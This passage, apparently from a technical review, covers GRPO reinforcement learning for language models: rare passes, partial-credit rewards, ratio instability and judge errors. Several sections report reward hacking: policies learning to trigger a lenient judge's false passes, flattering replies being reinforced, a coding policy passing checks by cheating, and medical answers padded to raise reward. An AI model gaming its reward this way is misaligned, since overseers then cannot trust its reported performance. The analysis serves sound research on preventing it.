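| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Plyusov and colleagues found that accuracy with one attempt rose steadily with group size, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was lowest with groups of eight. They also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that the starting model rarely wrote. GRPO made these solutions less likely at every group size, most of all with groups of eight.

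F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is the number of passing responses, G is the group size and γ was usually 0.5. In a group of eight, this leaves 94% of the update when one response passes, 71% when four pass and 35% when seven pass. For a rarely met specification, F-GRPO would therefore change little at first and would not reduce the noise from lone passes. It would help later, when the policy passes often and might otherwise settle on one stock reply.

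A simpler change had much of the same effect. Lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's average update size raised the 256-attempt score from 64.1% to 69.2%, and adding a KL penalty raised it to 72.0%. Yue and colleagues had found that a small KL penalty lowered the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, so the penalty's effect appears to depend on the setup. Besides uncommon solutions, a policy can lose the ability to solve whole problems. In a maze task, GRPO solved 67% to 77% of mazes within 256 attempts, depending on group size, and F-GRPO solved 76% to 97%. Because each maze had only one accepted route, GRPO's lower scores must come from mazes the policy could no longer solve. A policy could likewise lose its rare passes on one prompt while learning from others.

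### A run that collapsed

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) documents a collapse while training models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the evidence. The reward was a weighted sum of up to five terms, such as one for keeping to the evidence when the user claims to be an expert. A smaller model calculated most terms by scoring whether one text implied or contradicted another. Each group had four responses.

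In the first version, the average reward rose and then collapsed. By step 400, the policy had moved towards hedging replies that averaged under 60 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model had reached 0.74. Mohsin and colleagues explain that these replies all earned similar low rewards, so their standard deviation approached zero and the advantages vanished.

That explains why learning would stop, but not why the policy kept moving away from the reference model. If the rewards are graded, dividing by the standard deviation may explain the movement. When three responses score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Only an exact tie makes the advantages zero, so near-ties can turn meaningless differences in score into full-sized updates. A pass-or-fail judge produces exact ties instead, so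 this collapse is weak evidence about how a single pass in a group affects training.

The second version gave no reward to responses under 60 words, and its divergence and response length stayed stable. The final method also fine-tuned the model on answers written without pressure from the user and used a KL coefficient of 0.2, five times the value that Shao and colleagues used. The final method's reward grew most steadily. With Llama 3.1, its divergence averaged 0.004 and its responses averaged about 271 tokens. It is uncertain which change mattered most, because Mohsin and colleagues blame the same collapse on the missing length limit in one place and on a lower KL coefficient in another.

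The length limit would not suit every specification. In the running example, a correct reply takes about 15 words, so a minimum of 60 would remove nearly every pass.

### Instability from the probability ratios

GRPO training can also collapse for a reason unrelated to how often responses pass. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the ratio ρ, which compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the old one. GRPO multiplies each token's update by its own ratio. Each ratio is based on a single sampled token, so it adds noise that builds up over long responses. Zheng and colleagues report that they often could not reverse the collapse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

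The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, or experts, for each token. In one such model with 48 layers, about 10% of the experts used for the same response were different after a single update, and the token probabilities then jumped. An earlier remedy, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old policy had used and made the current policy use the same ones when computing the ratios.

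Their method, GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = ( π_θ(oᵢ) / π_old(oᵢ) )^(1/Lᵢ)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so much of the noise averages out. If the ratios of 1,000 tokens varied independently by about 1%, their mean would vary by only about 0.03%. GSPO's clipping limits are therefore narrow, 0.03% below 1 and 0.04% above it. In training on mathematics and coding, GSPO was stable without Routing Replay and learned faster than GRPO did with Routing Replay.

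GSPO calculates advantages the same way as GRPO, so the only passing response in a group of eight still gets an advantage of +2.65. Switching to GSPO would not make a rarely met specification easier to learn, so a developer first needs to know whether rare passes are causing the run's problems.

The most direct way to test whether the ratios cause the instability is to make only one update per batch of responses. Every ratio then stays at 1, apart from small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. If the run is still unstable after the same number of updates, the ratios are probably not the cause. Zheng and colleagues split each batch across four updates, which allows the ratios to move away from 1.

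A second test raises the pass rate to around 50%, for instance by putting the specification in the prompt, while keeping the model, response length and number of updates per batch unchanged. Rare passes are the more likely cause if the instability disappears, and the ratios are more likely if it remains.

The training log can also help show whether rare passes or noisy ratios are causing the instability. If rare passes are the cause, sudden changes in the policy should follow steps with few mixed groups, and the new habits should resemble the responses that happened to pass. If noisy ratios are the cause, instability should increase with response length, and the ratios should spread out and reach the clipping limits more often in the later updates of each batch. The share of clipped tokens is useful only for comparing runs of the same method, because GSPO clips about 100 times as many tokens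 as GRPO even when training goes well. If turning on Routing Replay stabilises a mixture-of-experts model's run, unstable ratios were at least part of the problem.

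## All-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards for specifications with several requirements

A specification often has a low pass rate because it combines several requirements. A developer can give partial credit by having the judge mark each requirement separately and using the share met as the reward. Almost every group then contains responses with different rewards, so the policy can learn more from the same responses. Partial credit also changes what the policy learns, because a response can receive most of the reward and still break the specification.

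### How requirements multiply

In the running example, each requirement is met in 20% to 60% of responses, but all four are met in only about 2%. A longer specification can be met just as rarely even when each requirement is easy. If the requirements are independent, about 2% of responses meet all ten when each is met in 68% of responses, or all 17 when each is met in 80%.

An all-or-nothing reward has the advantage of favouring the requirement met least often. Raising the rate of correct first sentences from 20% to 30% lifts the pass rate by 1.08 percentage points, while raising the rate of single reasons from 60% to 70% lifts it by only 0.36 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) states that when independent requirements must all hold, the gain from improving one is proportional to the product of the other requirements' rates. Under partial credit, each of the two improvements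 raises the average reward by 0.025. However, at a 2% pass rate, about 85% of groups of eight contain no passing response, so the all-or-nothing reward provides no learning signal in those groups.

Partial credit removes that obstacle. With the invented rates, the number of requirements that a response meets is distributed as follows.

| Requirements met | Reward with partial credit | Share of responses |
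|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 34.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2% |

The chance that eight responses all earn the same reward is now about one in 1,800.

### What the average reward hides

Suppose only 0.5% of the policy's first sentences say that the belief is false, and the other three rates stay the same. In 96% of groups of eight (0.995⁸), no response meets this requirement, so the rewards in those groups carry no information about it. The rewards still differ because of the other three requirements, and the policy learns those. If it learns to meet all three every time, the average reward rises from 0.36 to 0.75. That looks like success in the training log, although at most one response in 200 meets the whole specification. A developer would notice only by logging each requirement separately.

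Partial credit still helps somewhat with the rare requirement. Under an all-or-nothing reward, about one group in 230 would contain a pass at the start of training, whereas one in 25 contains a response that meets the rare requirement. With partial credit, a response can earn credit for the rare requirement without meeting all the others, but the policy still has to produce the rare behaviour before GRPO can reinforce it.

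Even then, the reward may discourage the behaviour that meets the rare requirement. A reply that opens with "That is false" but hedges, praises and gives three reasons earns 0.25. The other replies in its group earn 0.36 on average, so GRPO usually makes this reply less likely, including its opening. With the invented rates, 13% of the replies that meet the rare requirement are of this kind.

### Failed responses that beat the average

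Partial credit also lets GRPO reinforce responses that fail. If three replies in a group of four meet one requirement each and the fourth meets every requirement except the rule against praise, GRPO reinforces the fourth because it scores above the group's average.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three replies that meet one requirement | 0.25 each | −0.58 each |
| The reply that corrects the user but praises the question | 0.75 | +1.73 |

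No reply passes, but the update still makes every token of the last one more likely, including the compliment. This is acceptable if the policy later drops the compliment, but harmful if it settles on replies that include one.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in training Qwen3-8B to check other models' answers. The model read a question with two candidate answers and rated each from −2 to 2. It earned a positive reward for rating the correct answer higher, −1 for a tie or a mildly wrong ranking, and −2 for a badly wrong one. In one group the average reward was −1.125, which seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give. A response that earned −1 for a wrong ranking was therefore above average, with an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. In one early training batch, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

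Their method, CoRPO, replaces the group's average with a fixed threshold whenever the average is lower:

advantage = reward − max(threshold, group average)

With a threshold of 0, the wrong ranking gets −1 instead of +0.125. In the running example, a threshold of 1 would give the reply with the compliment −0.25 and the other three −0.75 each.

When every group's average reward is below the threshold, CoRPO subtracts the same number from every reward. As the derivation of GRPO's objective showed, this leaves the average update unchanged, so over many samples near misses still gain probability at the expense of worse failures. CoRPO mainly changes the size and sign of individual updates, which matters because a run has a limited number of samples. To stop rewarding near misses altogether, the developer has to change the reward.

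CoRPO's effects on accuracy were small and mixed. After training on coding questions, it averaged 65.5% on coding, against GRPO's 67.1%, and 61.7% on mathematics, against 60.2%. After training on mathematics, it was 1.5 points behind on mathematics and 0.2 points ahead on coding. CoRPO also learned hard coding problems more slowly. Halfway through the coding run, it solved 75.6% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, although the two finished within a point of each other. This delay is a concern for a rarely met specification, because nearly every response would start below the threshold.

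*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same fault in training that penalised long answers. A wrong answer could get a positive advantage if others in its group ran over the length limit, and a correct but long answer could get a negative one. The paper's remedy is to cap the advantage of wrong answers at zero and keep the advantage of correct answers positive.

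### Different successes with the same advantage

When GRPO adds up the rewards for each requirement before comparing responses, it loses the information about which requirements a response met and some of the information about how many. Suppose a group has two responses and the specification has two requirements. If one response meets neither requirement and the other meets one, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the other response meets both instead, the gap between the rewards doubles, but so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the advantages are still −1 and +1.

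*GDPO* proposes normalising each requirement's scores separately within the group, adding the results, and then rescaling them across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, a response that meets one requirement gets +1 in this example and a response that meets both gets +2. (The paper's own figures are 0.71 and 1.41, since it uses the sample standard deviation.)

The method also pays more for a success that is rare within the group. Suppose that one reply in a group of eight says that the belief is false but includes praise. Four other replies avoid praise but do not correct the user, and the last three do neither. Counting only these two requirements, the advantages are:

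| Replies | GRPO | GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| One that corrects the user | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| Four that avoid praise | +0.77 each | +0.62 each |
| Three that do neither | −1.29 each | −1.38 each |

GRPO gives equal credit for the rare correction and the common lack of praise, while GDPO gives more credit for the correction. This helps only in groups where the rare behaviour appears. When no response meets a requirement, the normalised scores for that requirement are all zero, as under GRPO.

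Normalising each requirement's reward separately does not always recover the lost differences. *GDPO* gives an example with three responses, where two meet only the first requirement and the third meets only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Separate normalisation gives each response a non-zero score on each requirement, but with equal weights the two scores sum to zero.

In the tool-calling experiment described earlier, GDPO produced correctly formatted responses 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% for GRPO, and its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2%. With a model twice as large, the gains were 0.6 points in formatting and 1.7 in accuracy. A second experiment rewarded models for correct mathematics and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 29.4% of AIME problems, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and exceeded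 the length limit less often. The advantage was less consistent with larger models. GRPO was ahead by up to 0.9 points on several benchmarks, and coding models trained with three rewards passed nearly the same share of tests under either method.

Both methods learned the easy reward first. In the mathematics runs with the smallest model, nearly every answer met the length limit after about 100 steps, while correctness fell. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length to three quarters or half of the weight on correctness hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to one quarter had a clear effect.

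Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the running example, a developer could similarly reward the absence of praise only in replies that correct the user.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still combines everything into one number before each update, so conflicting requirements still interfere with one another. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, criticise its fixed weights. When they trained a model to judge other models' responses, the reward for correct format stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other rewards were still rising. Their version raises the weight of any reward below its target and lowers the weight of any above it. This outperformed fixed weights in their tests,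 but a larger weight can't help with a requirement that no response in the group meets, because the advantage it multiplies is zero.

### Adding a judge's score to a hard check

A program can easily test some requirements, such as whether the first sentence contains the words "is false". A developer might add the result of such a pass/fail check to a judge's score for the rest of the reply. If the judge is lenient, the sum can reward replies that fail the check.

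Suppose none of four replies corrects the user's false belief, so all four score 0 on the check. The judge gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for tone, and the developer weights these scores by 0.5. The total rewards are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update strongly reinforces the reply with the best tone, even though it never says the belief is false.

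Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, call this a gradient leak. They trained a model to write small programs, each with a description of how other models should call it. If the description named a function that the program didn't contain, the hard check gave 0, but the judge only halved its score. A broken program with a judge score of 0.4 could therefore earn 0.2, enough for a positive advantage in a low-scoring group.

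In an early version of the system, the share of programs that failed the structural check jumped from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. Tam and colleagues attribute this jump to the mismatch between the check and the judge. But they also write that the system stopped processing such programs before the judge scored them, in which case the judge could not have rewarded them directly. The jump is therefore weak evidence for the leak, although the arithmetic behind the leak is still sound.

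They suggest setting the judge's score to zero whenever the hard check fails. In the example with four replies, all the rewards would then be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. That is better than learning the wrong thing, but it brings back the problem that partial credit was supposed to solve.

Other experiments also suggest that adding rewards can work worse than multiplying them. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans that a second, fixed model turned into programs. Rewarding only programs that passed their tests raised the success rate from 50.5% to 52.3%. Adding a score for how good the plan looked lowered it to 51.6%. Multiplying that score by the plan's measured benefit to the second model raised the rate to 54.9%.

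*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a correctness check with a score from a model that could recognise cheating. On one coding task, adding the two scores still rewarded a policy that passed the check by cheating, while multiplying them gave it no reward. On a bug-fixing task, the choice between adding and multiplying made little difference.

### MDP-GRPO

*MDP-GRPO* is an attempt to repair GRPO for partial credit on instructions with several requirements. It names three faults in the way GRPO normalises rewards within a group, all of which can occur in the running example:

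- Small differences become large advantages. If seven replies meet three requirements and one meets two, the last gets −2.65, the same as if the others had met all four and it had met none.
- The level of success disappears. A group with seven replies that meet no requirement and one that meets one gets the same advantages as a group with seven that meet three and one that meets four.
- A group in which every reply earns the same reward gets no advantages at all.

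The training set had 3,000 prompts, each with one to six requirements on such things as format, length, punctuation and forbidden words. Programs checked every requirement, so there were no judging errors. The reward was the share of requirements met. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained for one pass through the data, with groups of eight or four responses.

The method makes up to four changes to GRPO. One is to sample the responses in a group at different temperatures, from nearly always choosing the most likely token to choosing more freely, so that they differ more. Varying the temperature could backfire when the policy rarely meets a requirement, because responses sampled at a low temperature are close to the policy's usual behaviour and will tend to miss that requirement.

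Another change adds an absolute measure of success, called an anchor, to the comparison within the group. For a prompt with C requirements and a response that earns reward r, the anchor is

δ = 2√C (r − 0.5)

The anchor is 0 for a response that meets half of the requirements. With four requirements, it is +2 for a response that meets all of them and −2 for one that meets none. The final advantage is a weighted average of GRPO's usual advantage (80%) and the anchor (20%). Groups with identical rewards can now provide a training signal, unless every response meets exactly half of the requirements.

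Before averaging, the method passes both numbers through a function that limits their size and makes failures count for more:

1.25 tanh(0.8v) if v is positive, and 2 tanh(0.8v) if v is negative

The idea comes from prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of why losses weigh more on people than equal gains. In a group of eight with one better response, the function cuts that response's advantage from +2.65 to +1.21 and lowers each of the other seven from −0.38 to −0.59. The last, optional change applies a stronger KL penalty to responses with a negative advantage.

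The anchor makes the problem of reinforced failures worse. If all eight replies meet three of the four requirements, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, whereas the anchor gives each +0.17, which makes all eight more likely even though they break the specification. CoRPO's threshold would make them all less likely. The two methods differ because *MDP-GRPO* counts meeting more than half of the requirements as good, while Garg and colleagues reserve positive advantages for correct responses.

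The table below gives the share of prompts on which a response met every requirement, after training with groups of eight. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, and FollowBench checks responses with programs and judges. The third test set has 500 prompts made the same way as the training data. The last column gives the best result from any version of the method, including those with only some of the changes.

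| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | MDP-GRPO | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, IFEval | 45.1% | 62.4% | 64.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemma, own test set | 18.8% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma, FollowBench | 52.9% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama, IFEval | 46.8% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama, own test set | 20.8% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Llama, FollowBench | 59.8% | 58.9% | 59.1% | 59.9% |

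The full method beat GRPO in every row, but by less than half a point in two of them. On the method's own test set, the gain for Llama was two prompts out of 500. On FollowBench, Llama did slightly worse after training with the full method than before training. In every row, a version with only some of the changes beat the full method, though the winning version varied by test.

Some partial versions were worse than GRPO. With Llama, the version with only the function that limits advantages scored 23.6% on the method's own test set and 57.6% on FollowBench. According to the abstract, the method raises strict success on Llama by up to 5.0%, but the largest gain in the strict results is 4.0 points, from the version with only the anchor.

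With groups of four, the full method beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Sampling at several temperatures helped more than it did with groups of eight, probably because the rewards in a smaller group are more likely to be all the same. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

These results support modest fixes to GRPO when a program can check each requirement. They provide less evidence about specifications that need a judge, and *MDP-GRPO* lists subjective and stylistic requirements as a limitation.

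### Experiments with partial credit and strict rewards

*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at the data company Scale AI that trained Qwen2.5-14B to complete office tasks by calling tools such as calendars, databases and customer-support systems. Each of the 3,000 training tasks had a list of essential and optional steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each step pass or fail, and the reward was the share of essential steps passed.

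On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, the average share of items covered rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The share of tasks scoring at least 0.50 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, and the share scoring at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Dumitru and colleagues attribute the gains to partial credit, because over 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task and would have earned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. That is plausible, since GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of attempts that all score the same. However, they report neither a comparison run with an all-or-nothing reward nor the share of tasks completed in full. One of their sample attempts finds the right support agent but wrongly tells the user that billing tickets fell by 100%. Partial credit could still reward such an attempt.

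Direct comparisons have given conflicting results about which reward is better. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training a model to follow complex instructions. The all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on its benchmark, partial credit scored 53.6, and an equal mixture of the two scored 55.7. The paper suggests that the all-or-nothing reward kept training focused on meeting every requirement, and that judging each requirement separately may have added errors. In the experiments on HiR, the method that rewrites instructions to fit failed responses, partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward by just under a point for all three models.

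The starting pass rate may explain part of the disagreement. A strict reward works well if the policy already passes fairly often, but fails if the policy almost never passes. The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this explanation, since the strict reward worked only after a period of training with partial credit.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues approach the choice mathematically in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). They take the update from a perfectly accurate strict reward as the ideal and ask which imperfect judge comes closer to it. Averaging many separate verdicts reduces random error, but partial credit pays for responses that should earn nothing. For a failing response, partial credit is guaranteed to be at least as close to the ideal if

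(e + aΔ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

K is the number of requirements and Δ is the share that the response meets. When the judge gives one overall verdict, it wrongly passes the response with probability f. It wrongly passes an unmet requirement with probability e. The number a is the difference between the judge's pass rates on met and unmet requirements. The result assumes that the judge's errors on different requirements are independent.

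Suppose a specification has four requirements and the judge passes 95% of met requirements and 5% of unmet ones. For a response that meets one requirement, the guarantee applies only if a single verdict would wrongly pass such responses at least 14% of the time. For a response that meets three, the threshold is 59%. Partial credit is therefore a poor substitute for a reasonably accurate strict judge when near misses are common. But the formula counts any departure from the strict update as an error, even when every response in a group fails and the strict reward provides no learning signal. It therefore does not account for the main reason to use partial credit when the policy rarely meets the specification.

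### Rules that must hold and wishes that can be traded

The best evidence of how partial credit can affect a model's behaviour comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. On a benchmark with the same kind of criteria, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an urgent referral was clear, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model did the scoring on both. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria for that case.

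The reward explains much of this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Training a policy to maximise this reward therefore favours adding easy details much more than getting the main decision right.

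The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria held. This recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method also rewrote each group as a single description with a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, better than the ordinary sum but well below the untrained model.

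The same kind of reward did no such damage in creative and professional writing. Two judges who saw no criteria preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in almost every comparison. The difference may be because the strengths of a piece of writing can partly make up for its flaws. A vivid story can still be good with one clumsy sentence, but length and friendliness don't make up for burying the advice to call an ambulance.

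A developer can apply the same distinction to a preference specification. Suppose it has one safety rule and ten wishes about style, and the reward is the share of all 11 that a response meets. A response that breaks the safety rule but fulfils every wish scores 0.91. One that keeps the rule and fulfils seven wishes scores 0.73, so GRPO gives the unsafe response a higher advantage. An all-or-nothing reward for all 11 would fix this but make rewards much rarer. If each wish independently holds in 80% of responses, all ten hold in only 11%, and a response that fulfils nine would get no credit.

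Two recent methods treat different kinds of requirement differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response that clearly fails an essential criterion receives no reward, and additional criteria count only once the essential ones are satisfied. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives partial credit for positive criteria but cancels it if the judge confirms a serious violation. In the example with 11 requirements, either method would give the unsafe response 0 and the safe one credit for the seven wishes it meets.

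This works best when the policy already keeps the hard rule most of the time. If 98% of responses are safe, a group of eight nearly always contains several safe responses that differ in style, and any unsafe one stands out with a reward of 0. If the policy rarely keeps the hard rule, many groups again earn nothing. In the running example, a developer might insist on the correction and treat the other three requirements as wishes. If 20% of replies contained the correction, 83% of groups of eight would have at least one reply that earns something, but if only 0.5% did, 96% of groups would earn nothing. The developer would then have to make corrections more common before requiring them for any reward, for instance by putting the specification in the prompt or fine-tuning on demonstrations.

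## How the judge's wrong verdicts change what is learned

The calculations so far mostly assume a judge that makes no mistakes, but real judges pass some bad responses and fail some good ones. False passes do more damage when the policy rarely meets the specification, because bad responses then far outnumber good ones. Even a judge that wrongly passes only one bad response in 20 can then give most of its passes to bad responses.

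### False passes at a low pass rate

Suppose that 2% of the policy's replies in the running example meet the specification, and that the judge passes 90% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones. The observed pass rate is then

q = (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.067

Good replies contribute 0.018 of this pass rate, or 27% of the passes. A training step with 256 replies would have about 17 passes, 12 or 13 of them for replies that break the specification. The table shows results for the same judge at other true pass rates, with groups of eight.

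| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Deserved share of passes | Mixed groups | Mixed groups with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% | 43% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% | 69% | 57% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

False passes make a difficult specification look easier to learn than it is. At a true pass rate of 2%, the logged pass rate is more than three times as high, and there are nearly three times as many mixed groups as a perfect judge would produce. But in 68% of these mixed groups every pass is false, so their updates reinforce only responses that fail the specification. Even a specification that no response could meet would have a logged pass rate of 5%.

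Some judges are worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a weak judge applying written criteria in science that passed 19.8% of the criteria it should have failed and failed 4.4% of those it should have passed. If a policy met a requirement 2% of the time, about 91% of that judge's passes would be undeserved.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

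The effect on training depends on which bad responses the judge passes. Consider a kind of response that the judge passes with probability f. From the formula for the advantage, its average advantage in very large groups is

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If the judge's errors are random, a good reply has an f of 0.90 and an average advantage of +3.3, while a bad reply has an f of 0.05 and an average advantage of −0.07. Training still favours good replies on average. Most passes go to bad replies, but they are spread over so many kinds of bad reply that no single kind gains from them.

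Now suppose the judge passes one kind of bad reply 60% of the time: a reply that corrects the user and then praises the question. If such replies are rare enough to leave q almost unchanged, their average advantage is +2.1, so training makes them more likely even though every one of them breaks the specification. In groups of eight, the three averages are smaller (+2.0, −0.04 and +1.3) but have the same signs.

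By this formula, GRPO reinforces any kind of response that the judge passes more often than the policy's average response. When the average pass rate is 6.7%, a kind of bad response that passes 10% of the time is reinforced. When the average is 50%, that kind is discouraged, and the one that passes 60% of the time gets an advantage of only +0.2. Wrong verdicts can therefore reinforce bad responses much more easily when the policy rarely passes.

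Good replies pass more often than flattering ones in this example, so if the policy keeps producing good replies, they should eventually outnumber the flattering ones. But they start at only 2% and may disappear from the samples once flattering replies fill most groups. If the judge passed flattering replies more than 90% of the time, good replies would have no advantage.

### How much random error training tolerates

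*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors using a model in which every response is either good or bad. The direction of learning depends on J, the judge's pass rate for good responses minus its pass rate for bad ones. In the running example, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. When J is positive, bad responses become rarer. When J is zero the policy drifts, and when it is negative bad responses come to dominate. Because the model has only one kind of bad response, it cannot represent a judge that passes some kinds more often than others.

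Random errors also weaken the average update. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that in very large groups it keeps this share of its error-free size:

J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

With the judge from the example, the update in large groups keeps 85% of the size it would have with an error-free judge when the true pass rate is 50%, but only 48% when it is 2%. In groups of eight, the update keeps about 80% at a 2% pass rate, because small groups limit the weight of a rare pass even when the judge is right.

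El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that random errors lower the pass rate at which training with a KL penalty settles. In the earlier calculation with a starting rate of 2% and a very strong penalty (β = 1), the pass rate settled near 20%. With this judge, it would settle near 16%, though it would still approach 100% if β were 0.04.

Their experiments on grade-school mathematics showed larger losses than that last figure suggests. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 74.3% accuracy with correct rewards. Accuracy fell to 69.4% with 10% false passes and 20% false fails, and to 48.4% with 40% false passes and 50% false fails. These runs used Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs also had a fixed length and no clipping. In a short test, they found that restoring clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about six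 percentage points.

El Mansouri and colleagues propose estimating a judge's two error rates on a labelled sample, then using them to restore the updates to roughly the size they would have had without errors. With a real reward model as the judge, this correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. It treats all passes in a group alike, so it does not distinguish deserved passes from false ones. It also assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, which would not hold if the judge were more lenient towards flattering replies.

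The two error rates did not fully predict the outcome even in these experiments. One reward model wrongly passed 2.0% of bad answers and wrongly failed 39.2% of good ones, for a J of 0.59. Another wrongly passed 21.6% and wrongly failed 32.4%, for a J of 0.46. Without the correction, both policies trained with Dr. GRPO ended up less accurate with the first reward model than with the second, even though the first had the higher J.

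The most optimistic results come from coding. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. With no results reversed, the trained model averaged 89.0% on held-out problems. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of the results, and within about two points at 30%. The margin of error is wider than these differences, and at 20% the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

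In these runs, Plesner and colleagues either reversed all the results in a group or left them all unchanged. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Errors on individual responses did more harm. At a 10% error rate, they lowered the best score from 90.0% to about 86%, while whole-group errors lowered it to 89%, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

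Errors that reverse every verdict in a group are especially harmless when passes are rare, because they turn an all-fail group into an all-pass group, and both have advantages of zero. Errors on individual responses instead turn all-fail groups into mixed ones, which creates updates that reward failed responses. The model in these experiments also started with an average score of 49%, far from the situation in which most passes are false.

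Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, conclude that wrong labels do much more harm than earlier results suggested. They found that some of the data used to show that training tolerates wrong labels contained many correct ones. After they removed the correct labels, models trained on wrong labels did 8% to 10% worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. In a database query-writing task, human labelling errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

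The two sets of results concern different errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew their random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel over training. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes and stayed the same, so training kept rewarding the same wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat what triggers the error. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and most tasks were mathematical.

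### False passes that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested different error patterns on arithmetic problems, where an exact checker could measure true performance throughout. Trained with correct rewards, their two models improved from solving about 20% of the problems to about 90%. The researchers then changed the checker to make particular mistakes.

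Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker also passed answers that were close to correct, the models soon produced them almost every time. Nearly every response then earned a reward, so the groups stopped providing a learning signal and accuracy levelled off.

Other versions of the checker passed any response that contained a chosen word, and the results depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that, for one model, rewarding a polite opening word left accuracy stuck at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. Rewarding another word, which usually appeared in responses that imitated computer code and then made up a result, reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The models learned the whole way of responding that normally went with the second word, rather than simply inserting it into good solutions.

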